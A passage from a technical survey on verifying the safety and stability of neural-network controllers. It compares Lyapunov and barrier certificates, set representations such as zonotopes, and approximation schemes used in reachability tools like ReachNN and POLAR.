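Certificate functions avoid the step-by-step computation. A Lyapunov function V is zero at the target state, positive everywhere else, and decreases at each step, so V(g(x)) < V(x) for every x except the target. For the loop x(k+1) = 0.5·x(k), the function V(x) = x² works because it falls to a quarter of its value at every step. This inequality proves that every run converges to zero, even though the box enclosures of the same loop kept growing.

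A barrier function h proves safety instead. It is negative on all unsafe states, and wherever h(x) ≥ 0 it satisfies

∇h(x) · f(x, π(x)) ≥ −α·h(x) for some α > 0.

The right-hand side is zero on the boundary, where h(x) = 0, so h cannot decrease there. A run that starts with h(x) ≥ 0 therefore never reaches an unsafe state.

In both cases, the verifier checks an inequality over a region of states just once, with no horizon and no error that builds up from step to step. This is an advantage for requirements without a time limit, and it fits the high scalability rating that Manganaris and colleagues give these methods. They also credit certificate methods with not needing an explicit model, but that applies to learning a certificate from sampled runs. A proof has to cover every state in the region, and as they point out, a function learned this way may violate its conditions outside those runs.

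Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, show how much this can cost. They trained policies and Lyapunov functions together for continuous-time systems, then tried to verify them with an extended version of α,β-CROWN:

| System | State variables | Result | Verification time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four small systems, two of them in two versions | 2 | Proof of convergence to a small set around the target | 3 to 4 s each |
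| Cart with a pole to balance | 4 | Proof of convergence to a small set around the target | 76,443 s (21 hours) |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane | 6 | Proof that runs never leave a certain set | 209,504 s (58 hours) |
| Quadrotor in three dimensions | 12 | No proof, but over a million sampled runs converged | – |

The two-variable results are much faster than those from dReal, the general-purpose solver used in much of the earlier work, which took between 114 s and 39,265 s. But the time rises by a factor of about 20,000 from two variables to four. These are different systems, so the number of variables may not account for all of the increase.

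Part of the cause is that the verifier splits the region into smaller and smaller boxes until its bounds are tight enough, and more variables usually mean many more boxes. In continuous time, the Lyapunov condition also multiplies the gradient of V by the plant's motion, and linear bounds on such products are loose. For the twelve-variable quadrotor, a longer search often still found states that violate the condition, although every sampled run converged.

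Discrete-time conditions avoid the gradient, and better training can also make verification easier. The α,β-CROWN tutorial reports that a model for the planar quadrotor was five times faster to verify when trained with the verifier's own bounds than when trained on counterexamples. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) uses networks that are positive away from the target by construction, which leaves fewer conditions to check. Extending the method to higher-dimensional systems is future work.

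Barrier functions have similar limits. In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) identify verification as the main computational bottleneck, constrained by network size and the number of state variables. They enclose the barrier network and its gradient between linear functions and refine the regions where the bounds are too loose, which lets them verify larger networks than earlier solvers could.

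All of this assumes that there is already a certificate to check. Long, Cortés and Atanasov (2025) write in *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* that a classical Lyapunov certificate "is difficult to construct for a learned control policy". A mountain car, for example, has to drive away from its goal to gain speed, so the distance to the goal is not a Lyapunov function, and a valid one has to account for the whole manoeuvre.

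Long and colleagues build a certificate by adding a correction to the value function that reinforcement learning already produces, and they drop the requirement that it decrease at every step. They report certifying policies trained on two standard benchmark collections. An already trained policy can therefore be certified, but this still takes a search that may fail.

Reachability analysis can also give a partial result when it fails to verify the full horizon. If an enclosure first touches the unsafe set at step 30, the analysis has still proved that the first 29 steps are safe, whereas the user learns nothing about the policy if nobody finds a certificate.

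Akinwande and colleagues call forward reachability "a dominant approach" specifically for reach-avoid specifications, which is a fair description. These specifications already have a time horizon, and a proof that a robot eventually settles near its goal doesn't show that it arrives within six seconds. For stability, Lyapunov functions remain the standard tool. "Scalable" is also a relative term. Manganaris and colleagues note that most successful demonstrations of set propagation involve small simulated systems, such as quadrotors and simplified cars.

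## Which kinds of set are used, and what does each cost?

A tool has to store every enclosure as a finite list of numbers, so it picks a family of shapes, called a set representation, to use as enclosures. An operation is exact for a family if applying it to members of the family always gives another member, because then the tool adds no error. No family in use is exact for all the operations the loop needs. Network layers and linear plants apply linear maps. Disturbances and error bounds require sums, where A + B contains a + b for every a in A and b in B. Flat obstacles require intersections with a half-space, the set of points where h·x ≤ f. Nonlinear plants multiply variables, and the policy applies ReLUs.

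### Boxes, ellipsoids and polytopes

A box is a set {x : l_i ≤ x_i ≤ u_i}, such as [−1, 1] × [0, 2], and takes 2n numbers to store in n dimensions. *Algorithmic Verification of Continuous and Hybrid Systems* (2014), a survey of the older theory, explains that the intersection of two boxes is always a box, but a rotated box or a union of boxes generally isn't. ReLU maps a box exactly to another box because it acts on each coordinate separately. For example, it maps [−1, 1] × [0, 2] to [0, 1] × [0, 2].

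An ellipsoid is a stretched ball, {c + Mz : ‖z‖ ≤ 1}. For example, c = 0 and M = diag(2, 1) give the ellipse x²/4 + y² ≤ 1. Applying a linear map gives another ellipsoid exactly, with c and M each multiplied by the map's matrix. Adding two ellipsoids usually requires an approximation, because the sum may not be an ellipsoid (a disc plus a line segment has the shape of a running track). *Ellipsotopes* (2021) notes that ellipsoids can quickly become conservative for this reason, and a loop with disturbances needs a sum at every step. Ellipsoids suit Gaussian noise better, because its confidence regions are ellipsoids.

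A polytope is a bounded set {x : Cx ≤ d}, with one row of C for each flat face. For the triangle x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0, x + y ≤ 1, C has three rows. To intersect two polytopes, a tool stacks their rows, and *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) removes the redundant ones by linear programming. Even computing the smallest box around a polytope in n dimensions takes 2n linear programs, according to *Backward Reachability Analysis of Perturbed Continuous-Time Linear Systems Using Set Propagation* (2023).

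Linear maps and sums of polytopes are exact but can take a great deal of computation. Applying an invertible matrix A only requires replacing the constraint matrix C with CA⁻¹. A network layer with more inputs than outputs is not invertible, so the tool has to eliminate variables. *Automated Reachability Analysis of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Adaptive Polytopes* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2022) reports that the usual elimination methods typically have doubly exponential complexity. Storing corners instead of faces makes linear maps easy, but a twelve-dimensional box has 4,096 corners and only 24 faces.

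Many tools therefore fix the directions of the faces beforehand and only compute how far out each face lies. Entesari and Fazlyab distinguish two sources of error, poorly chosen directions and inexact bounds on the network. They derive the directions from the plant and the network's weights and drop near-duplicates. For a six-variable quadrotor over 12 steps, this required solving 426 bounding problems and took 214 s. A method with 12 fixed directions per step took 19 s but produced looser sets.

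### Zonotopes and constrained zonotopes

A zonotope is the set

{c + α1·g1 + … + αl·gl : −1 ≤ αi ≤ 1},

where the vectors gi are its generators and the numbers αi its factors. The generators (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) around the origin give a hexagon of area 12. A linear map multiplies the centre and the generators by a matrix, and a sum adds the centres and joins the two lists of generators.

This description is far shorter than a list of faces. Kochdumper and Althoff (2019) point out in *Sparse Polynomial Zonotopes* that the number of faces can grow like the binomial coefficient C(l, n − 1) for l generators in n dimensions. With 20 generators in six dimensions, that coefficient is 15,504, while the centre and generators take 126 numbers.

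Zonotopes can also represent how quantities vary together. In the earlier cruise control example, the line of states from distance 56 at speed 29 to distance 66 at speed 35 is a zonotope with centre (61, 32) and one generator, (5, 3). Safety requires distance − 1.4·speed to be at least 10. This quantity is 16.2 at the centre and changes by at most 5 − 4.2 = 0.8, so its minimum is 15.4 and the states are safe. In the box, distance and speed vary separately, so the quantity can change by up to 5 + 4.2 = 9.2 and its minimum is 7, below the required 10.

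The same trick links state and action, provided the tool records which factors they share. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* (Trapiello, Combastel and Zolghadri, 2023) gives every factor a permanent label. In its example, a plant follows x(1) = −x(0) + u and x(2) = −x(1) + u, with the action u held constant and both x(0) and u in [−1, 1]. Labels let the tool cancel the u terms and find that x(2) = x(0), so x(2) stays in [−1, 1]. Without labels, the computed range grows to [−2, 2] for x(1) and [−3, 3] for x(2).

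Every zonotope is symmetric about its centre, so a cut with a half-space usually produces something else. A constrained zonotope solves this by adding linear equations Aα = b on the factors. For example, cutting the square x = α1, y = α2 along x + y ≤ 0 takes one new factor and one equation,

α1 + α2 + α3 = −1.

As α3 runs from −1 to 1, x + y runs from 0 down to −2, which leaves exactly the lower triangle.

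Constrained zonotopes can represent every bounded polytope, and their linear maps, sums and intersections are exact and need only matrix operations. Zhang and Xu (2022) use them for closed loops in *Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems Based on Constrained Zonotopes*. Simple checks are harder than with ordinary zonotopes. Testing whether a constrained zonotope touches an obstacle requires solving a linear program, whereas the range of an ordinary zonotope in any direction is a sum of absolute values.

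Star sets, which NNV uses, are similar but constrain the factors with inequalities instead of equations. The same triangle is x = α1, y = α2 with α1 ≥ −1, α2 ≥ −1 and α1 + α2 ≤ 0. *Sparse Spectrahedral Shadows for State Estimation and Reachability Analysis* (2025) develops a family of convex sets that includes shapes with both flat and curved boundaries.

### Polynomial zonotopes and Taylor models

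None of these shapes fits the arc y = x² from the discussion of wrapping, because they are all convex. A polynomial zonotope can fit it, because its factors may appear in products and powers:

{c + Σ (α1^e1i · … · αp^epi)·gi + Σ βj·hj : αk, βj in [−1, 1]}.

The arc y = x² for x between −1 and 1 is exactly α·(1, 0) + α²·(0, 1), with α in [−1, 1]. An ordinary zonotope would have to replace α² with 0.5 + 0.5ε, where ε is a new factor. This preserves the range [0, 1], but ε varies independently of α, so the arc becomes a rectangle of area 2.

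Polynomial zonotopes can represent the results of linear maps, sums and products of variables exactly, but not those of cuts or unions, since a polynomial zonotope is always in one piece. Xie and Alanwar prove that no polynomial zonotope of any degree equals the graph of a sigmoid over an interval, so smooth networks can't be represented exactly either. Tools therefore add an error bound for each activation function, which the terms βj·hj can hold.

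Exact bounds are harder to compute for a polynomial zonotope than for a zonotope. For α in [−1, 1], the exact range of α + α² is [−0.25, 2], but the quick rule in *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* bounds each term separately and gives [−1, 2]. A tool can therefore have a tight set and still fail to prove that the set avoids an obstacle.

Storage depends on the number of different products of factors. Earlier versions reserved a generator for every possible product up to a given degree. With 20 factors and degree 10, that is 30,045,015 generators, even for a set that uses only one. Kochdumper and Althoff's sparse version stores only that one. The number of products can still grow quickly, because squaring an expression with h terms and keeping the original terms can leave h(h + 3)/2 terms, or 5,150 for h = 100.

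A Taylor model stores the current state as a polynomial in the initial state plus an interval. For x0 in [−1, 1], it might be

x = 0.5·x0 + 0.1·x0² + [−0.01, 0.01].

The action is another such polynomial in x0, so it stays linked to the state. Kochdumper and Althoff show that a polynomial zonotope can represent any set that a Taylor model describes. The two representations differ mainly in the remainder. With several state variables, a Taylor model's remainder is a box and is subject to the wrapping effect, whereas the vectors hj in a polynomial zonotope just rotate.

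### Hybrid zonotopes and exact ReLUs

A hybrid zonotope is a constrained zonotope in which some factors can only be −1 or 1. For example, 2b + 0.5α with b in {−1, 1} describes two separate intervals, [−2.5, −1.5] and [1.5, 2.5]. Each piece is a constrained zonotope.

A hybrid zonotope can represent a ReLU exactly. Over inputs from −a to a, the ReLU's graph has a flat segment from (−a, 0) to (0, 0) and a sloping one from (0, 0) to (a, a). *Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks* obtains both from the parallelogram with corners (−a, 0), (0, 0), (a, a) and (0, a). A copy shifted by (−a, −a) meets the original only along the flat segment, and a copy shifted by (a, 0) meets it only along the sloping one. One binary factor selects which copy to intersect with the original, and the two intersections together form the graph. The representation uses four continuous factors, one binary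 factor and two equations.

Connecting the neurons adds another equation per neuron. A neuron needs a binary factor only if it is undecided, meaning its input takes both signs over the current set. The encoded network doesn't change between steps, so the tool builds it once and intersects it with the current set at each step.

Searching through the combinations of binary factors still takes a lot of computation. Even finding the exact range of all n coordinates requires solving 2n mixed-integer programs. The construction also assumes a linear or piecewise-linear plant. *Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis* (2025) applies these sets during training.

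The table compares the families. In its operation columns, "yes" means that the operation is exact, even if it is slow.

| Shape | Linear map | Sum | Half-space cut | Union | Product of variables | ReLU | Can be non-convex | Links state and action | Storage in n dimensions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Box | no | yes | only along an axis | no | no | yes | no | no | 2n numbers |
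| Ellipsoid | yes | no | no | no | no | no | no | only in a joint set | n(n + 3)/2 numbers |
| Polytope | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no | only in a joint set | n + 1 numbers per face; faces can multiply |
| Zonotope | yes | yes | no | no | no | no | no | linearly | n numbers per generator; one more generator per undecided neuron and step |
| Constrained zonotope, star set | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no | linearly, with constraints | several more factors and constraints per undecided neuron and step |
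| Hybrid zonotope | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | exactly, for ReLU policies and linear plants | as above, plus one binary factor per undecided neuron and step |
| Polynomial zonotope | yes | yes | no | no | yes | no | yes | by polynomials | one generator per product of factors |
| Taylor model | except the remainder | yes | no | no | up to a degree limit | no | yes | by polynomials, except the remainder | up to C(n + d, d) coefficients per variable at degree d |

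### One square, several enclosures

Rotating the square [−1, 1] × [−1, 1] by 45 degrees and then applying a ReLU to each coordinate shows how the entries interact. The rotation produces a diamond with corners at distance √2 ≈ 1.414 from the origin, and the ReLUs map it onto the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1.414, 0) and (0, 1.414).

| | Area after the rotation | Area after the ReLUs |
| --- | --- | --- |
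| True set | 4 | 1 |
| Box | 8 | 2 |
| Zonotope | 4 | 3.5 |
| Constrained zonotope | 4 | 1.75 |

The box doubles in area to enclose the diamond, and the ReLUs then clip it to a square with sides of 1.414. The zonotope represents the diamond exactly, but it has to replace each ReLU with a sloping band, 0.5z + 0.354 ± 0.354 for an input z. The band includes outputs as low as −0.707, even though a ReLU's output is never negative.

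The constrained zonotope can add the constraints that each neuron's output is at least 0 and at least z. Together with the top edge of the band, these constraints confine each neuron to a triangle. The resulting set is the clipped square with one corner missing. A hybrid zonotope would give the true area of 1.

By area alone, the box beats the zonotope. In a closed loop, though, the link between state and action can matter more. The one-dimensional loop from the discussion of dependency loss, where x(k+1) = x(k) + 0.5·π(x(k)) and π(x) = relu(−x) − relu(x), shows why. With x = α, the zonotope method replaces the two neurons with

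relu(x) → 0.5α + 0.25 + 0.25ε1,
relu(−x) → −0.5α + 0.25 + 0.25ε2.

The action is then −α − 0.25ε1 + 0.25ε2. Its range is ±1.5, which is worse than the ±1 that the box method found. But the next state is

α + 0.5u = 0.5α − 0.125ε1 + 0.125ε2,

with a range of only ±0.75, because most of the action cancels against the state.

Each further step also multiplies the zonotope's range by 0.75. After ten steps the range is ±0.056, compared with ±57.7 for the box and ±0.001 for the true set. The constrained zonotope gives the true range here because its triangles narrow to a point at both ends of the input range, where the extreme next states occur.

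### Keeping the description small

These gains require more storage. In the loop above, each step adds two factors to the zonotope, but eight factors and six equations to the constrained zonotope, because Zhang and Xu's method adds four factors and three equations for each undecided neuron. With 100 undecided neurons at each of 50 steps, the constrained zonotope would gain 20,000 factors and 15,000 equations, and every check against an obstacle would require solving a linear program of about that size.

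Tools therefore reduce the number of generators from time to time. This is called order reduction, because the order of a zonotope is its number of generators divided by the dimension n. A common method keeps the longest generators and encloses the sum of the others in a box, which needs only n generators. In the example with the square, the final zonotope has four generators and an area of 3.5. Enclosing all four in a box reduces the number of generators to two but increases the area to 4.5.

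Besides increasing the area, boxing introduces generators whose factors have no link to the initial state, so later terms that should cancel no longer do. Each boxing step can also restart the wrapping effect. Trapiello and colleagues limit their sets to 200 factors and merge the least significant ones. They preserve the initial state's factors when they want to find out later which part of the initial set to split.

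Another way to save storage with polynomial zonotopes is to approximate some neurons linearly, since linear approximations create no new products of factors. The polynomial-zonotope paper does this on the ACAS Xu networks, using quadratic approximations in the first two layers and linear ones in the other four.

A tool can relax a hybrid zonotope by letting a binary factor take any value between −1 and 1. For a single neuron, this turns the exact graph into the triangle described above. *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems via Hybrid Zonotopes* (2022) constructs its reachable sets so that relaxing all the binary factors gives their convex hull, the tightest convex enclosure. Relaxing neuron by neuron is generally looser. For the rotated square, it gives an area of 1.75, although the true set is convex and has area 1.

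*Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) chooses which neurons to relax by the area of the triangle, −l·u/2 for inputs from l to u. A neuron with inputs in [−1, 1] scores 0.5 and one with inputs in [−0.1, 2] scores 0.1, so the method would relax the second first. The user sets the number of binary factors, and raising it never enlarges the enclosure.

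### What the experiments found

Zhang and Xu's 2022 comparison is the easiest to interpret because they compared the sets with the exact answer. The plant is a double integrator, a point whose state variables are position and velocity and whose acceleration is set by the policy. The policy is a small ReLU network, and the analysis covers five steps. They ran every method on the same computer and measured how much larger the last set was than the exact one, as a fraction of the exact set's size.

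| Method | Time | Relative excess |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Constrained zonotopes, exact pieces | 1.2 s | 0 |
| One constrained zonotope per step | 0.32 s | 0.8 |
| Linear programs | 0.03 s | 330 |
| Linear programs, initial set split | 0.89 s | 19 |
| Semidefinite programs | 56 s | 207 |
| Semidefinite programs, initial set split | 2,049 s | 11 |

Using one constrained zonotope per step was more accurate than the best splitting method and took a third as long as the fastest one. Only the two versions with constrained zonotopes proved that the loop avoids a chosen unsafe region. However, the other methods ran with default settings, and five steps of a two-variable linear plant are an easy test for a method whose exact version can grow exponentially.

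Trapiello and colleagues tested longer horizons in 2023, on twelve problems derived from five systems in the 2021 competition. Using labelled zonotopes, they proved eight safe and showed definite violations in three, all without splitting. One of the successes was the cruise control problem with the initial box given earlier, which took 0.1 s to analyse with time steps of 0.1 s and 0.44 s with time steps of 0.001 s. Another analysis covered 20,000 steps in 1.5 s. These proofs apply to discretised plants, so they do not cover continuous motion.

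The remaining problem was a double pendulum with a wide initial set, where the accumulated error grew too large. After 19 splits, the method verified it in 5.1 s. Each step took little computation, so there was time to compensate for the shape's limited accuracy by splitting, at least with four state variables.

The polynomial-zonotope paper first compares kinds of set on random networks with two inputs, two outputs and 50 hidden neurons. Zonotopes and star sets could only give convex enclosures, while polynomial zonotopes followed the bent output sets and fit them more closely than Taylor models did. The paper attributes the advantage over Taylor models partly to their rapidly growing remainders and partly to a better polynomial fit.

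Its closed-loop tests use ten benchmark systems. For an airplane with twelve state variables, the analysis took 7 s and JuliaReach took 29 s, while Sherlock failed. For cruise control with a tanh network, the analysis took 2 s, and two tools based on Taylor models took 312 s and 1,512 s. But it failed on one small tanh system that one of them verified in 3 s. The other tools' times come from their own publications, and the tools also differ in how they approximate the network and the plant, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the shape.

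Xie and Alanwar's 2026 experiments are better controlled, but they compare two ways of approximating nonlinear functions on the same polynomial zonotopes, not different set shapes. In 280 paired runs on plants with polynomial equations, the results were identical to the last bit because the representation is exact for such plants and needs no approximation. On other plants, whether a proof succeeds can depend on the approximation. At high polynomial degrees, Xie and Alanwar attribute the limit on accuracy to the box representation, so the boxes used inside even a flexible shape can limit its accuracy.

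### Which shape suits which problem?

For a linear plant with a small ReLU policy, hybrid zonotopes or exact pieces make sense when the safety margin is too narrow for any approximation. They are practical only when few neurons are undecided, so they work best with small initial sets and short horizons. For a larger ReLU network, constrained zonotopes or star sets are usually the better compromise, especially if the obstacles have flat sides, because cuts and intersections stay exact.

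Ordinary zonotopes with shared factors suit long horizons and plants that are close to linear over the current set. They are particularly convenient when the requirement is a single linear inequality, as in cruise control, because checking it takes one short sum. If a wide initial set makes them too loose, splitting that set may take less computation than switching to a different set shape.

Polynomial zonotopes and Taylor models are worth their extra storage when the plant multiplies state variables or when the reachable set bends noticeably, as it often does with strongly nonlinear plants and wide initial sets. They also work well with smooth networks, for which hybrid zonotopes are no longer exact. Boxes are rarely adequate for the whole loop, but the other methods use them to get a quick range for each neuron before approximating it.

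## How are nonlinear functions replaced by simpler ones?

Choosing a set shape settles what a tool can store. To push that set through a tanh neuron, or through the sine in a pendulum's equation, the tool also needs an approximation scheme, a rule that replaces the nonlinear function by a simpler one with a guaranteed error bound. In the form that Xie and Alanwar use, the scheme receives a function g and a range from m − w to m + w for its input. It returns a simpler function q and a number r such that

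|g(x) − q(x)| ≤ r for every x in the range.

The tool applies the simpler function q to the set and then adds the interval [−r, r], called the remainder. Soundness depends only on |g(x) − q(x)| ≤ r holding for every x in the set, where g is the original nonlinear function, so a poorly fitting q makes the enclosure larger but not wrong. Some schemes instead enclose g between a lower and an upper function.

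The shape limits the choice of scheme because an ordinary zonotope can only use a linear q, while a polynomial zonotope or a Taylor model can use a polynomial. There is still a choice to make within those limits, since many lines bound the same neuron and many polynomials of degree four approximate the same sigmoid.

### Intervals

The crudest scheme replaces a function g with its range over the input interval [l, u]. ReLU, sigmoid and tanh never decrease, so their exact range is [g(l), g(u)], which takes two evaluations to compute. The scheme works for any activation or plant function whose range a tool can bound.

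Interval arithmetic also discards every link between input and output. The one-dimensional loop from the earlier sections follows x_next = x + 0.5·π(x), with π(x) = relu(−x) − relu(x), and starts in [−1, 1]. Interval arithmetic bounds the next state by [−1.5, 1.5], although the true set is [−0.5, 0.5].

### Linear relaxation and the choice of slope

A linear relaxation bounds a nonlinear function between two linear functions of its input. For a ReLU with inputs from l < 0 to u > 0, Li and colleagues use the chord u·(x − l)/(u − l) as the upper line. The lower line is a·x, with any slope a from 0 to 1.

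In the loop, both neurons have inputs in [−1, 1], so

a·x ≤ relu(x) ≤ 0.5x + 0.5,
−a·x ≤ relu(−x) ≤ −0.5x + 0.5.

The policy subtracts relu(x), so an upper bound on π combines the upper line of relu(−x) with the lower line of relu(x):

π(x) ≤ −(0.5 + a)·x + 0.5.

Substituting this into the plant gives x_next ≤ (0.75 − 0.5a)·x + 0.25. The right-hand side is largest at x = 1, where it equals 1 − 0.5a. By symmetry, x_next is at least −(1 − 0.5a).

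| Slope a | Range of the action | Range of the next state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | ±1 | ±1 |
| 0.5 | ±1.5 | ±0.75 |
| 1 | ±2 | ±0.5 |
| True range | ±1 | ±0.5 |

With a = 0.5, the two lines are parallel and form the same band used for the zonotope, so the result is again ±0.75. With a = 1, the next state is exact.

The two columns move in opposite directions, so the slope that gives the exact next state gives the loosest range for the action. A tool that tuned its slopes for the network alone would pick a = 0 and lose the exact bound on the next state. If the plant were x_next = x − 0.5·π(x) instead, the bound would be 1.5 + 0.5a, and a = 0 would be exact for the next state too. The best slope therefore depends on how the plant uses the action.

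No rule that considers one neuron at a time can determine this. For example, minimising the area between the two lines does not single out a slope on [−1, 1], because a·x averages to zero and the area is 1 for every slope. Tools instead optimise the slopes against the final quantity, usually by gradient descent, in the method known as α-CROWN. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a sound bound, so the optimiser can stop at any time. Akinwande and colleagues describe the results as competitive with linear programming, and the computation runs well on graphics processors.

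In a deep network, the tool builds the bound backward from the output:

1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the neurons in the last layer.
2. For a lower bound, replace each neuron that has a positive weight by its lower line, and each neuron that has a negative weight by its upper line.
3. Write the neurons' inputs in terms of the layer before, and add up the coefficients.
4. Repeat until only the network's inputs remain, then take the minimum of this linear function over the input box.

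Adding up the coefficients in step 3 lets terms cancel. Interval arithmetic gave the range [0, 2] for relu(x) + relu(−x). Here the two chords add up to 1 and the two lower lines to 0, so the bound is the true range, [0, 1]. The lines depend on the range of each neuron's input, which the tool finds beforehand by running the same procedure with each neuron in turn as the output.

Smooth functions need different lines. The sine curve bends downward between 0 and π, so the chord lies below it and a tangent lies above. Between −π and 0 the curve bends upward, so the chord is the upper line and a tangent is the lower one. If the range includes zero, both lines are tangents.

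A product x·y of two variables can be bounded below by two planes and above by two others. For x and y in [−1, 1], one lower plane is x + y − 1. The gap between the product and this plane is (1 − x)(1 − y), which reaches 4 at x = y = −1, although the product only ranges over [−1, 1]. Halving both ranges divides the largest gap by four, so a verifier often has to split its region many times when the plant or a Lyapunov condition contains products.

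### Piecewise-linear bounds

Several line segments fit a curve better than one. *OVERT* (2021) applies this idea to the plant of a discrete-time closed loop. According to *Polyhedral Enclosures*, the tool first splits the range at the points where the curve switches between bending upward and bending downward. On an upward-bending piece, connected chords form the upper bound and connected tangents form the lower bound, and an optimiser places the break points to minimise the area between the two. On a downward-bending piece, the tangents form the upper bound and the chords form the lower bound.

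Replacing x² on [−1, 1] with m chords over intervals of equal width gives a maximum error of 1/m². The maximum error is 1 with one chord and 1/16 with four, so the user can make it as small as necessary by adding chords.

The plant may combine trigonometric functions, their inverses, exponentials and logarithms by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The policy must be a ReLU network. Because such a network is piecewise linear, the tool encodes it exactly alongside the bounds on the plant, and only the plant adds approximation error. In the running example the plant is linear, so the next state would be exactly ±0.5. The drawback is that every undecided neuron and every extra segment adds a choice to the resulting mixed-integer program.

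Akinwande and colleagues turn such a chain back into a single line with a free slope. If L is the piecewise-linear lower bound and a the chosen slope, the line is a·x + b with

b = the minimum of L(p) − a·p over the break points p.

The difference L(x) − a·x is piecewise linear, so its minimum always lies at a break point, and the line is sound for any a. The same formula works for plant functions of several variables, where ordinary linear relaxation has rules for only a fixed list of basic operations.

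A single linear bound is loose where the function curves, and splitting the input range makes the bound tighter. For x² on [−1, 1], the best linear upper bound is the constant 1. If the range is split at zero, the upper bound on the right half can be x, and the largest gap between the bound and the function falls from 1 to 1/4.

### Taylor, Bernstein and Chebyshev polynomials

A Taylor polynomial of degree N copies the value and the first N derivatives of g at the centre of the range. The standard bound on its error is

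max |g^(N+1)| · w^(N+1) / (N+1)!,

where g^(N+1) is the next derivative and the maximum runs over the range. Derivatives of the sine never exceed 1, so a cubic has an error of at most w⁴/24. That is 0.0026 for w = 0.5 but 0.67 for w = 2. Taylor polynomials are excellent on narrow ranges and deteriorate quickly on wide ones.

The remainder also grows when a tool combines approximations. Suppose x = x0 + [−0.1, 0.1] with x0 in [−1, 1]. Squaring x gives x0² plus a remainder of ±0.21, about twice the original remainder, because squaring multiplies that remainder by the polynomial's range. Terms above the degree limit go into the remainder too. The scheme also requires derivatives, so it can't handle a ReLU whose input range includes zero.

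Bernstein polynomials need only function values. On a range [a, b], the polynomial of degree k is

Σ g(a + i·(b − a)/k) · C(k, i) · t^i · (1 − t)^(k−i), with t = (x − a)/(b − a),

where i runs from 0 to k and C(k, i) is the binomial coefficient. This works for any continuous function. For relu on [−1, 1], degree 1 gives the chord and degree 2 gives (x + 1)²/4. Such a polynomial never falls below an upward-bending function, and for a ReLU its largest excess is always at zero. The error bound is therefore a single evaluation, here 0.25. Lowering the polynomial by half of that leaves a remainder of ±0.125.

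In the loop, the squared terms from the two neurons cancel, so the action becomes −x ± 0.25 and the next state is within ±0.625. Degree 4 polynomials tighten this to ±0.594. The bound approaches the exact ±0.5 slowly as the degree rises, while a line with the right slope gives ±0.5 directly.

A Chebyshev interpolant of degree N agrees with g at N + 1 points, which lie closer together near the ends of the range. This spacing spreads the error over the whole range instead of concentrating it far from the centre, as a Taylor polynomial does. With the same information about derivatives, the guaranteed error bound is 2^N times smaller than Taylor's, or 16 times smaller at degree four.

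| Scheme | Activation functions | Plants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intervals | Any with a computable range | Any with a computable range |
| Linear relaxation | ReLU, sigmoid, tanh, GELU, softmax and others | Arithmetic, powers, roots, exponentials, logarithms, trigonometric functions |
| Piecewise-linear bounds | ReLU | Discrete time; arithmetic on elementary functions |
| Taylor | Differentiable ones, such as sigmoid and tanh | Smooth equations |
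| Bernstein | Any continuous one, including mixtures | Tools use it for the network and Taylor models for the plant |
| Chebyshev | Useful for sigmoid, tanh and softmax; no benefit for ReLU | Arithmetic on one-variable functions; no benefit for polynomials |

### From ReachNN to POLAR-Express

ReachNN (Huang et al., 2019) introduced Bernstein polynomials to the field by fitting one polynomial to the whole network. The fit is exact on the running example because the whole network equals −x, and a Bernstein polynomial reproduces any linear function.

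Bounding the error is the difficult part. A theoretical bound uses the network's Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the output can change with the input. For two inputs with equal ranges, reducing that bound to 1% of L times the range would take a polynomial of degree 5,000 in each input. ReachNN therefore divides the input box into small cells, measures the error at each cell's centre, and adds L times the cell's diagonal to cover the points in between. In the running example, with L = 1 and 100 cells, the action would be −x ± 0.02 and the next state would be within ±0.51.

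ReachNN proved properties that interval bounds could not. In one test, the plant was x1′ = x2, x2′ = u·x2² − x1, and the network mixed ReLU and tanh neurons. With interval bounds on the policy, the enclosure grew too large to be useful after about 25 control steps. ReachNN proved in 589 s that the loop reaches its goal at step 35. For a pure ReLU network on the same plant, ReachNN took 3,184 s and Sherlock took 41 s. Sampling also limits how many inputs the network can have, because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

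*POLAR* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2021) avoids that growth by approximating each neuron separately and passing Taylor models through the network layer by layer. It computes both a Taylor and a Bernstein polynomial for each activation and keeps whichever leaves the smaller remainder after composition with the incoming Taylor model.

Comparing the two before composition would be misleading. In the paper's example, two cubics approximate the same sigmoid with errors of about 0.0002, and the slightly less accurate one gives the better result. The incoming set has an uncertainty of ±0.1, which the sigmoid's slope of about 0.25 reduces to ±0.025. That is still about a hundred times either cubic's own error, so how a polynomial transmits earlier errors matters more than how well it fits.

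POLAR's other technique reduces wrapping inside the network. Each layer multiplies the incoming remainder by a matrix, and enclosing the result in a box every time would enlarge it. POLAR instead stores the original interval with the product of the matrices so far and computes a box only at the end. This takes time quadratic in the number of layers rather than linear.

The main test was a quadrotor with twelve state variables and a sigmoid policy with three layers of 64 neurons. POLAR enclosed the reachable states over 50 control steps in 1,271 s. Verisig 2.0, which also uses Taylor models, took more than five hours for three steps, and its remainders reached 10¹⁵ on the fourth. NNV ran out of memory on the first step.

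Huang and colleagues also switched off each of the two techniques in turn. For an initial set of radius 0.1 and cubic polynomials, storing the remainders with their matrices reduced the final remainder from 0.0018 to 0.00022, while adding Bernstein polynomials changed almost nothing. The largest set they could handle had a radius of 0.4, and the analysis succeeded on it only with both techniques and polynomials of degree four. Even then, POLAR used Bernstein polynomials for only 3.25% of the 9,600 activations. Running time grew quickly with the size of the initial set and much more slowly with the size of the network.

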